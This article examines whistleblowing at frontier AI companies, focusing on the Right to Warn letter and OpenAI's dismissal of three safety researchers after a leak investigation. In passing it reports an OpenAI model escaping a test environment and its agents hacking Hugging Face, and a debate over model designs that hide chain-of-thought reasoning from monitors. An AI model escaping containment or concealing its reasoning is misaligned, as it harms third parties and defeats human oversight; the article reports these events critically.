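# Whistleblowers at AI companies: how their claims are judged and what happens to them afterwards

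## What counts as whistleblowing at an AI company

Whistleblowing is when someone inside an organisation discloses wrongdoing or serious danger to a person or body able to act on it. At an AI company, the insider is usually a researcher, an engineer or a member of the safety staff. The wrongdoing may be familiar from other industries, such as ignoring a security hole, or rare outside AI, such as continuing to build a technology that the insider thinks could escape human control. (The phrase "AI whistleblower" can also refer to AI models that report their own users, which is a separate subject.) Most recent cases come from a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok).

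In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), the management scholars Near and Miceli defined whistleblowing as the disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" within their employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to act. *The Sound of Silence*, a Canadian government review of the research, describes this as perhaps the most frequently used definition.

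At AI companies, whether a disclosure counts as whistleblowing depends mostly on whether the practice it reports is "illegitimate". Near and Miceli, who took the term from the sociologist Max Weber, call an activity legitimate if an organisation's members and society accept that the organisation has the authority to do it. Staff who dislike a legitimate decision and suggest a better one are not blowing the whistle. But people disagree about whether a private company has the authority to build something that some of its own staff think might kill everyone, so the definition can't settle the hardest AI cases by itself.

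Scholars also disagree about who has to hear the complaint. Some count only disclosures to outsiders. Near and Miceli count internal ones too, because an employee who goes over a manager's head already challenges the chain of command. Under the definition in *Whistleblowing*, an Oxford University Press textbook entry, the recipient may be inside or outside the organization but must be someone the insider has no authority to contact. De Maria, in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, adds the condition that the whistleblower suffers as a result. This seems a mistake, because it makes the label depend on how the employer behaves. Excluding internal reports would also miss much of what happens in practice. The nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) studied six named cases at AI and technology companies and found that most of the insiders had first raised the matter internally.

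Near and Miceli treat whistleblowing as a process of four decisions. An observer decides whether something is wrong, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the activity, and then whether to punish the person who reported it. They cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees who were asked which two factors mattered most to them. About 80 per cent named the chance that a report would do some good, and about 40 per cent named protection from retaliation.

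### Leaks, resignations and lawsuits

A leak is any release of confidential material without the employer's permission, whatever the motive. It is also whistleblowing if the material concerns wrongdoing or danger and reaches someone who can act on it. In April 2024, OpenAI reportedly fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Untold Mag reports that he had warned that the company's security against foreign threats was "egregiously insufficient".

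Plenty of leaks are not whistleblowing at all. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* is a catalogue of 16 anonymous disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026. One entry is the news that Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project, had completed no deals six months after its announcement. That embarrassed the company, but it is hard to see whom it endangered. (AIWI exists to support insiders, and it did not ask the companies for their side.)

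Resigning in protest is also different from whistleblowing. Near and Miceli borrow the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "voice" (speaking up) and "exit" (leaving), either of which a person can do without the other. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". As quoted in Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, the letter described a general tension between values and actions and named no particular misdeed. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, came closer to whistleblowing in October 2026 with an essay for The Atlantic. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises the essay as an insider's account of a company that fixes safety problems only after they emerge. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the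 Labs is Broken* reproduces a passage in which Robinson wrote of "joining a parade of former colleagues".

A lawsuit against an employer usually comes after the whistleblowing. Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, sued the company and its parent SpaceX in June 2026. NDTV's *Elon Musk's XAI Accused Of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* reports that Kim alleges xAI fired Kim for repeatedly objecting to weak safeguards on Grok. If Kim's account is right, those internal objections were the whistleblowing. The suit seeks damages for the firing, so its outcome may not establish whether Grok was dangerous.

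### Three kinds of claim

An insider may disclose a fact about conduct, report what colleagues believe, or forecast harm. Insiders tend to mix the three, and each needs a different kind of proof.

In a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting at OpenAI until April 2024, made a claim about Microsoft's conduct. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board that was supposed to review new models before release. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without that board's approval, and some OpenAI staff believed the new version contained the unreleased model GPT-4. Microsoft denied this and said the India tests had used no OpenAI models. Records or first-hand witnesses could show whether the test happened as Kokotajlo described. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey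 reported, according to AIWI's summary, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety committee's approval. How much this supports Kokotajlo's claim depends on whether Hagey's sources were independent of him.

Documents can show that an employee raised a concern without showing that the concern was justified. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reported on emails in which two employees warned executives that nobody was properly monitoring OpenAI's newest models during testing. The reporters saw the messages, which is good evidence that the employees gave the warning. Evidence on whether the monitoring was inadequate would be in the test logs and in what the models went on to do.

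Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, made a claim of the second kind, writing that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. Surveys, or colleagues willing to speak under their own names, could confirm that they believe this, but not that the belief is true. Coxon made no matching claim about conduct, and reported in an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop* having seen no case of Anthropic compromising safety to outlast its competitors.

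Forecasts are the hardest claims to check. In the same 2024 article, Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent. No internal document could verify that number, and the absence of a catastrophe would not refute it, because the forecast leaves a 30 per cent chance of that outcome. Outsiders can examine a forecaster's reasoning and record on dated predictions. Kokotajlo also made a dated prediction, giving a 50 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a program able to do anything a human can, would exist by 2027.

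### Why AI differs from finance or medicine

A banker who reports hidden losses or a nurse who reports falsified patient records can usually name the rule that someone broke, and an auditor or inspector can check the claim. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew on cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concluded that official programmes work better when they pay, protect and advise whistleblowers. Some of that should apply to AI, but an insider at an AI company is often less able to name a broken rule or identify something an inspector could check.

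Many of the harms that worry AI insiders break no law, but whistleblower statutes for private companies mostly protect people who report particular kinds of violation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the gap with an incident from July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The article imagines an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that person. (Koch founded AIWI, and the article argues for stronger law.) Nearly six weeks after the article appeared, Frenkel and colleagues reported a similar real case, in which the two OpenAI employees had sent their emails months before the attack, though to executives and not to the government.

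*AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, says that a law about catastrophic risk leaves out other risks, such as biased hiring software and damage to children's mental health.

The evidence is also technical and secret, and few people hold it. A company knows what its unreleased models can do, how long it tested them and which safeguards failed, and dangers can appear while a model is still in internal use. Outside testers see part of this, but the company can withdraw their access. Employers also have a real interest in keeping some of this information secret. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that executives fear giving staff free rein to release trade secrets under the name of whistleblowing. A detailed account of how a model evades its safeguards may give a regulator the proof it needs,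 but it may also help a rival or an attacker.

### Contracts and shares

Two kinds of contract limit what insiders can say. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids them to share the employer's confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the employer, even if the criticism rests entirely on public facts. Either can keep insiders quiet without going to court. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The GAO found that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

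Pay adds to the pressure because AI companies give staff much of their compensation as equity, meaning shares or share-like units. Equity "vests" once the employee has worked long enough to earn it. Coxon told Mills that this takes six months at Anthropic. Vested equity in a private company is hard to sell because it isn't traded on a stock exchange, so holders often have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges. An employer that can cancel vested units, or exclude a former employee from the sale, can keep pressuring that person long after the job ends. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers tied departing employees' equity to a contract, and Kokotajlo refused to sign them with about $1.7 million at stake.

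### The Right to Warn letter

News of those exit papers led within weeks to an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 4 June 2024. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Four current and two former employees signed anonymously. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier worked at Anthropic. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

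The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak duties to share it with governments, and none to share it with anyone else. That left employees among the few people able to hold the companies to account, while confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone except the companies themselves. They asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

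1. Neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. Give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may raise such concerns with the public as well as with those three bodies, so long as trade secrets stay protected.
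4. Do not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the fourth, the signatories wanted to keep the freedom to go public until an adequate anonymous channel existed. They accepted that, once it did, employees should use it first.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. Held also pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline for employees. The hotline only partly met the second request, because the signatories had also asked for a route to regulators and independent experts. Google did not comment. OpenAI had already acted on the first request by promising in May to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*,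 Anthropic said in July 2024 that it was removing similar terms and would not enforce the old ones, and in October OpenAI published a policy that forbids retaliation and affirms the right to report to government agencies.

Companies have the most reason to resist the fourth request, and the conflict behind it continues. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. Its stated reason, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, was that they had mishandled sensitive information.

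The letter disclosed little. On the day it appeared, Platformer complained that the only specific allegation in the surrounding press coverage was the disputed Bing test, but said the agreements themselves might explain the lack of detail. In De Maria's scheme, the letter looks more like a protest, which works through voice and group mobilisation, than like whistleblowing. Its influence came mainly through its demands. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts the state's governor had convened, discussed the letter in connection with whistleblower protection, and California passed a law with such protections that September.

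### Main disclosures, 2020 to 2026

- 2020: Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, loses the post after writing about the risks of large language models; Untold Mag calls it a dismissal, Google a resignation.
- 2021: Frances Haugen, formerly of Facebook, accuses the company of putting profit ahead of safety.
- 2024: Shane Jones of Microsoft reports that its AI image generator makes violent and harmful pictures; Microsoft changes the product, and AIWI lists Jones as still working there.
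- June 2024: Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the Right to Warn letter.
- July 2024: OpenAI insiders complain to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company's NDAs break federal whistleblower law.
- 2024: Suchir Balaji, formerly of OpenAI, objects publicly to its use of copyrighted material to build ChatGPT, as Bloomberg Government recounts.
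- September 2024: William Saunders tells the US Senate that companies are racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe.
- April 2025: Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing tell the Financial Times that it has cut safety evaluations from months to days.
- August 2025: A Meta employee's disclosure leads Reuters to report an internal policy that let chatbots hold "sensual" conversations with children; Meta confirms the document and revises it.
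- September 2025: More than 30 current and former xAI workers describe users' requests to Grok for child sexual abuse material, in a Business Insider report that AIWI summarises.
- December 2025: Four people tell WIRED that OpenAI has grown guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms.
- January 2026: OpenAI fires a safety executive who had objected to a product launch; the company denies any connection, Sayidali and colleagues note.
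- February 2026: Former X and xAI employees give the Washington Post internal documents about sexual content made with Grok.
- February 2026: Zoë Hitzig resigns from OpenAI over its advertising plans, and Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic, as Scripps News reports.
- June 2026: Devin Kim sues xAI and SpaceX, alleging dismissal for raising safety concerns.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and accuses both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", in posts quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.
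- September 2026: The New York Times reports the emails in which two OpenAI employees warned about the monitoring of model tests.
- October 2026: News breaks that OpenAI has dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.
- October 2026: David Robinson resigns from OpenAI and criticises its safety culture in The Atlantic.

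## What speaking out costs, and how employers respond

The employer makes the last of Near and Miceli's four decisions, which is whether to punish the person who reported. At an AI company, the pressure usually starts much earlier, with contracts that staff sign before they have anything to report. Most of the tools an employer can use against a whistleblower also have a legitimate use. Frontier developers hold secrets that rivals and foreign governments would like to steal, so a company might search an employee's messages to protect those secrets, to find a critic, or both.

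### Contracts and share sales

An NDA is the easiest of these tools to defend, because an engineer can pass on the main idea behind a new model's design in one conversation. Spying is also a real worry. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the arrest, weeks earlier, of a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. Even companies that are opening up to outsiders guard this kind of information. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, access close to an employee's. But it told its own staff not to share model architectures (the models' internal designs) with METR, according to a Wall Street Journal article that ran in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

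A non-disparagement agreement is harder to justify, because banning criticism based on public facts protects the company's reputation rather than any secret. An employer may fairly pay a departing employee for that protection in a settlement, but OpenAI's old exit papers put at risk equity that people had already earned.

Such a contract can deter employees even if a court would not enforce it. The GAO's finding about unenforceable NDAs fits an earlier study of non-compete clauses, which forbid an employee to join a rival. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a survey of about 11,500 American workers. Workers who had signed a non-compete were less likely to change jobs, both in states that enforce these clauses and in states that do not, such as California. Those who had turned down a competitor's offer often named the clause as a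 reason, even where it had no legal force, and they were more likely to do so if they expected a lawsuit.

The study measured job moves, not reports of danger, and people who sign non-competes may differ from people who don't. But the same effect should apply to NDAs. A void clause still deters people until someone pays a lawyer to confirm that it is void, and an insider who is only half sure that anything is wrong has little reason to pay for that advice.

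A company that controls when employees can sell their shares can keep them quiet even without a contract clause about speech. Companies have ordinary reasons to control when a tender offer happens and who may take part, since they care who owns their shares and at what price they trade. But employees whose savings are mostly in shares they cannot yet sell have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, so it doesn't need to threaten them. This pressure is hard to study because people who stay silent for fear of missing the next sale leave no evidence of it.

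### Leak investigations

When confidential material reaches a journalist, any company will want to know how it got there, and it has good reason to hurry if the leak is still going on. But the search tends to lead to people who had already complained, because they know the subject, have talked about it with many colleagues, and have a motive to make it public.

Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024 is an early example. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, reproduces his account with commentary. Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo about the risk of espionage and shared it with OpenAI's board after a major security incident, and that the personnel department then gave him an official warning for sharing it. Before the company fired him, he says, interviewers asked about his views on safety and security, his team's loyalty and what he had done when the board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman.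 The Free Press Journal gives his defence to the leak he was accused of, which was that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. If he described the interviews fairly, the investigators wanted to know about more than the leak, since questions about loyalty do little to trace a document. However, his account is the only evidence of what they asked.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

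The best-documented case began with an argument about how to monitor AI models. Many models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they answer, and people can read it to check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a paper that urged companies to preserve people's ability to read this reasoning. Its co-authors included Jasmine Wang, later a program manager on OpenAI's safety team, and senior people at OpenAI.

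Hindustan Times reports that in the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

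Korbak was meanwhile OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was investigating, with the company's permission, how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face in July. OpenAI wanted to keep METR away from its intellectual property, and Korbak said he had argued internally that METR would get too little access. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, so he was both a public critic of opaque designs and a contractor on an investigation that OpenAI had approved. Korbak wrote to him through OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages after a set time.

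On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating a leak, and its security team called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others. The investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the three's Signal messages with him. Some of the three had set those chats to delete automatically. About a week later OpenAI fired the three in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m. Korbak wrote afterwards that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

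The Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal broke the news, but they probably happened a little earlier. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) carried the company's statement by 2:04 p.m. Eastern time that day, before noon in San Francisco. If the 2 p.m. meetings were on San Francisco time, they took place on 30 September at the latest. They cannot have been much earlier, because Korbak, writing on 8 October, dated the dismissals to "last week".

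#### The reasons each was given

Each of the three describes a different explanation, and all three say that they never got one in writing.

Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. He replied that "talking to METR was my job". In the later Journal interview, he described the reason slightly differently, as a breach of trust for dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". The two versions are compatible if the complaint was about using Signal rather than about talking to METR at all.

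Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He and Korbak also said OpenAI's leaders had cited their disappearing messages.

Wang said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email, an explanation unrelated to outside researchers. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Wang said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work. She said she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. She also said that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately and told no one what it contained. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the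 company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what the company did object to.

#### The letter and the reply

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Much of it was about policy, asking the company to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, honour its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and let its own safety researchers talk freely with people elsewhere. They also denied being The Information's source for its article on Astra. They wrote that the abruptness of their dismissal was "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", and that they feared the company would use it as a reason to end its work with METR.

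OpenAI responded on 9 October with a note from its research leaders, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints in full. They wrote that the decisions to fire the three "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The research leaders mostly agreed with the three on policy. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that in an internal memo two days earlier, which OpenAI gave to the press, the company had said it "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

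The two sides agree that there was a leak investigation, that Korbak and Balesni used Signal with an outside researcher, that OpenAI had not approved the app for this, and that Wang had access to an executive's inbox. They disagree about whether any of the three gave confidential information to an outsider, which all three deny. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to The Information, and METR and Redwood say they take confidentiality seriously. The two sides also disagree about motive. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

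Nobody has said publicly what the sensitive information was. The Information's article set off the investigation, but OpenAI has not publicly accused the three of being the article's source, and the leaker may have been someone else.

#### What happened next

On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firing of what they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was a firing offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. According to the letter, OpenAI's answer to an earlier letter from Casar, on 31 August, had not mentioned the two employees' warnings about poor monitoring of its model tests. The new letter contained 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13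 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). It is unclear whether OpenAI has replied.

Despite fears that OpenAI would drop METR, the company signed agreements on 16 November with METR and three other organisations to assess its models from inside. All three dismissed researchers criticised the terms, which fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi shares that complaint and points out that anyone at OpenAI who now has to deal with the evaluators is in an awkward position. Three colleagues lost their jobs over some form of sharing with outsiders, and OpenAI has not said publicly where they crossed the line.

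That worry holds even if OpenAI was right to fire them. Staff can obey a rule they understand, but if they know only that someone broke it and was gone within a week, the safe course is to say as little as possible to everyone. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns, and he asked companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. He is hardly a neutral witness to the mood at OpenAI, but clear rules would help whichever side is right.

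### Public statements that give no details

OpenAI described the misconduct several times but never said specifically what the three had done. On 1 October it spoke of mishandled information and a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that they had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It told the Journal that using Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

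Employers have decent reasons to say little about people they have fired. The details may be private or secret, and a company that makes a specific accusation against a former employee may have to defend it in court. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they generally keep individual employment matters private and didn't think a public back-and-forth would resolve anything.

Privacy is a reason for not telling the public, but it doesn't explain why the three say they got nothing in writing. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them directly with any specific concerns, which it could have done without exposing anyone's private affairs. The company may have feared creating evidence for a lawsuit. That is a common concern for company lawyers and doesn't mean that OpenAI is hiding a bad motive.

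A vague charge also does more harm than a precise one might. Balesni could deny leaking a particular document, but he can't deny a "significant breach of trust" without knowing what it was, and a future employer may assume the worst. Wang wrote that colleagues were hearing "vague rumors internally to discredit us". No one else has confirmed this, but if it is true, the company was less discreet internally than in public.

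### The executive dismissed in January 2026

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026, after she had taken a leave of absence. She had opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica for verified adults. *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* (Thubron, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the source of nearly everything public about the case. According to the Journal's sources, the stated reason was a male colleague's accusation of sex discrimination, not a disclosure of secrets. Beiermeister told the paper that the allegation was "absolutely false". OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised and that she had made valuable contributions.

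Two other details in the report are suggestive but not conclusive. Beiermeister had set up a mentoring group for women at OpenAI, which might be connected to the complaint, though the report does not say so. Members of an advisory council on well-being had also asked the company to reconsider the launch of adult mode, so firing her alone would have done little to silence opposition, although it might have frightened others inside the company.

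The case is less clearly whistleblowing than the others. Beiermeister objected to a product her employer had announced openly, and arguing about such products was part of her job as policy chief. Her objection would count under Near and Miceli's definition only if the product itself was illegitimate, and many people would see the product as an ordinary business decision.

### Why outsiders can seldom tell retaliation from discipline

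Most of what the public has learned about the case fits both an honest leak investigation and an attempt by executives to get rid of two troublesome critics. Honest investigators at OpenAI would have looked first at Balesni and Korbak, who had campaigned against opaque designs, knew the subject, were in touch with Greenblatt, and might have wanted the public to know about Astra. Executives using the leak as an excuse to remove them would also have called them in and asked to see their phones.

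An investigator may reasonably see the disappearing messages as a sign that someone has something to hide, and they do destroy the record that might have cleared the sender. Korbak said they were a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. If he is right, many innocent people use them too, and finding them on a suspect's phone is weak evidence of wrongdoing. A company that forbids something many of its staff do can also punish selectively, because it can find a genuine violation by almost anyone it chooses to search.

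Timing is weak evidence for similar reasons. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a Fortune opinion piece co-written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, points out that OpenAI fired the three two days after its president, Greg Brockman, signed an accord with the White House that committed companies to work with an independent evaluator. Koch, Turner and Scorah, who help AI whistleblowers, read this as OpenAI punishing people for doing what it had just promised to do. But the leak investigation had begun before the signing, and a company planning to retaliate would have had good reason to choose a less embarrassing time.

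A better argument comes from Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, who thought it telling that OpenAI dismissed three people in simultaneous meetings yet gave each a different and rather weak reason. Employers who have already made up their minds often do look for reasons afterwards. But a single search of several people's phones and accounts may well turn up a different offence for each of them. OpenAI's later statements count more against it. The company pointed to a larger breach of trust, which it has not described, and told a newspaper that it had no problem with the access behind Wang's supposed offence.

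A third possibility is that the company acted in good faith and got it wrong. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that part of Balesni would prefer to blame "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". OpenAI's agents had hacked other organisations that summer and details of its newest model had reached the press, so its security staff may well have mistaken innocent employees for leakers. Even if the firings were a mistake, the three lost their jobs, and the effect on their colleagues would be much the same as if it had been deliberate.

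The most useful evidence would show how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same thing. Its investigators called in others besides these three. If some of them had also used disappearing messages with outsiders, but had never complained about safety and kept their jobs, that would point strongly to retaliation. Retaliation would look less likely if OpenAI had also fired people with no record of complaint for using such messages. The written policy would also help, as would any messages in which managers discussed the three before the leak. All of this is in the company's files. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that, for now, AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, because the victim of an incident can disclose it, as Hugging Face did when it announced the July breach before OpenAI.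 Rarely can anyone outside the company do the same for a personnel decision. A court can order a company to hand over its records, which is one reason suits such as Kim's against xAI matter to people who have no stake in them.

### How often employers retaliate

Research on other workplaces gives some idea of how common retaliation is, although the rate depends heavily on whom the researchers count. In 2010 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from US federal employees, surveyed about 42,000 of them. The board reported in *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) that about a third of those who believed they had been identified as the source of a report of wrongdoing also said they had been threatened with reprisal or had suffered it. The share was about the same in 1992.

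Surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US nonprofit, produced much higher figures. In 2017, 44 per cent of American employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, compared with 79 per cent in 2020. Employers are unlikely to have become that much more vindictive in three years. Some of the rise may come from how the survey measured retaliation, or from what people were willing to call retaliation.

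*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined more serious cases, 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the named employees who had brought a fraud to light, 82 per cent alleged that, as a result, they had been fired, had quit under duress or had their duties changed significantly. These employees resemble the best-known AI insiders more closely than the federal employees do, because they publicly accused a large company under their own names. But the sample probably overstates the risk for the average insider, because an employee who raises a problem quietly and sees the employer fix it will seldom appear in a study of corporate scandals.

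All three figures also rest on what employees perceived or alleged. Some will have mistaken ordinary discipline for retaliation. Others will have missed real retaliation, because an employer can pass someone over for promotion or leave them out of a project without their ever learning why.

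## How to weigh a claim that outsiders cannot check

An AI company holds most of the records that would settle a dispute with its critics. Outsiders have to judge an insider's warning without those records, often knowing little more than that the insider chose to give it. Probability theory has a standard method for working out which features of a report should change a listener's mind, and by how much.

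The method is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a claim with a 20 per cent chance of being true has odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are the listener's odds before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which the listener should hold afterwards. If an insider would be ten times as likely to make a certain report when the claim is true as when it is false, the ratio is 10, and odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4, or a chance of about 71 per cent. A ratio below 1 counts against the claim, and evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 should not change the listener's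 odds, even if it is dramatic.

Two people can agree about the ratio and still disagree about the claim, because they started with different beliefs. With a ratio of 10, someone who began at 50 per cent should end at 91 per cent, and someone who began at 1 per cent should end at about 9 per cent. This probably explains some of the disagreement about AI whistleblowers. People who already thought the companies were reckless find each new report convincing and others don't, and both groups may be handling the evidence correctly.

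The ratio also depends on which claim is at issue. A researcher's resignation can be strong evidence that they are sincerely worried but very weak evidence that they are right.

### What makes a report stronger evidence

Economists call an act a costly signal if it is credible because it would be too expensive for someone who was faking. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit papers, with about $1.7 million at stake, is the best-known example among AI insiders. A sacrifice strengthens a claim only if someone making a false claim would have been less willing to make that sacrifice. It is therefore good evidence against lying but much weaker evidence against honest error, because someone who is sincerely wrong will give up as much as someone who is right. In disputes about the dangers of AI, honest error is usually the bigger worry. A dated public prediction is better evidence against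 it, since a forecaster whose prediction fails loses some reputation, whether they were lying or just careless. Any sacrifice should also be measured net of what the speaker gains from the attention.

Direct access to the facts makes a claim more credible because it leaves less room for misunderstanding. An engineer who ran a safety test is unlikely to report wrongly that the company skipped it, while someone who heard about the test from a colleague could easily be repeating a mistake. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India without approval, so his claim was secondhand.

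Companies' investigations seem to favour secondhand reports. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019) describes an analysis of more than 2 million internal reports to over 1,000 listed US firms between 2004 and 2017. Managers were 47.7 per cent more likely to substantiate a secondhand report than a firsthand one. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) gives a much higher figure for the same research, "nearly twice as likely". In *Not just hearsay and rumor* (2024), Stubben, Burris and colleagues used experiments to find out why. Managers suspected firsthand reporters of acting in their own interest, and assumed that people pass on a colleague's concern only if it is legitimate.

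"Substantiated" here means that the company's managers accepted the report. If managers trust secondhand reports more to begin with, part of the gap may reflect that trust and not the truth of the reports. They have some reason for that trust, since a secondhand report has already convinced at least one other person. But managers can also find the original witness behind a secondhand report, which newspaper readers can't do, so the gap doesn't show that hearsay is better than observation.

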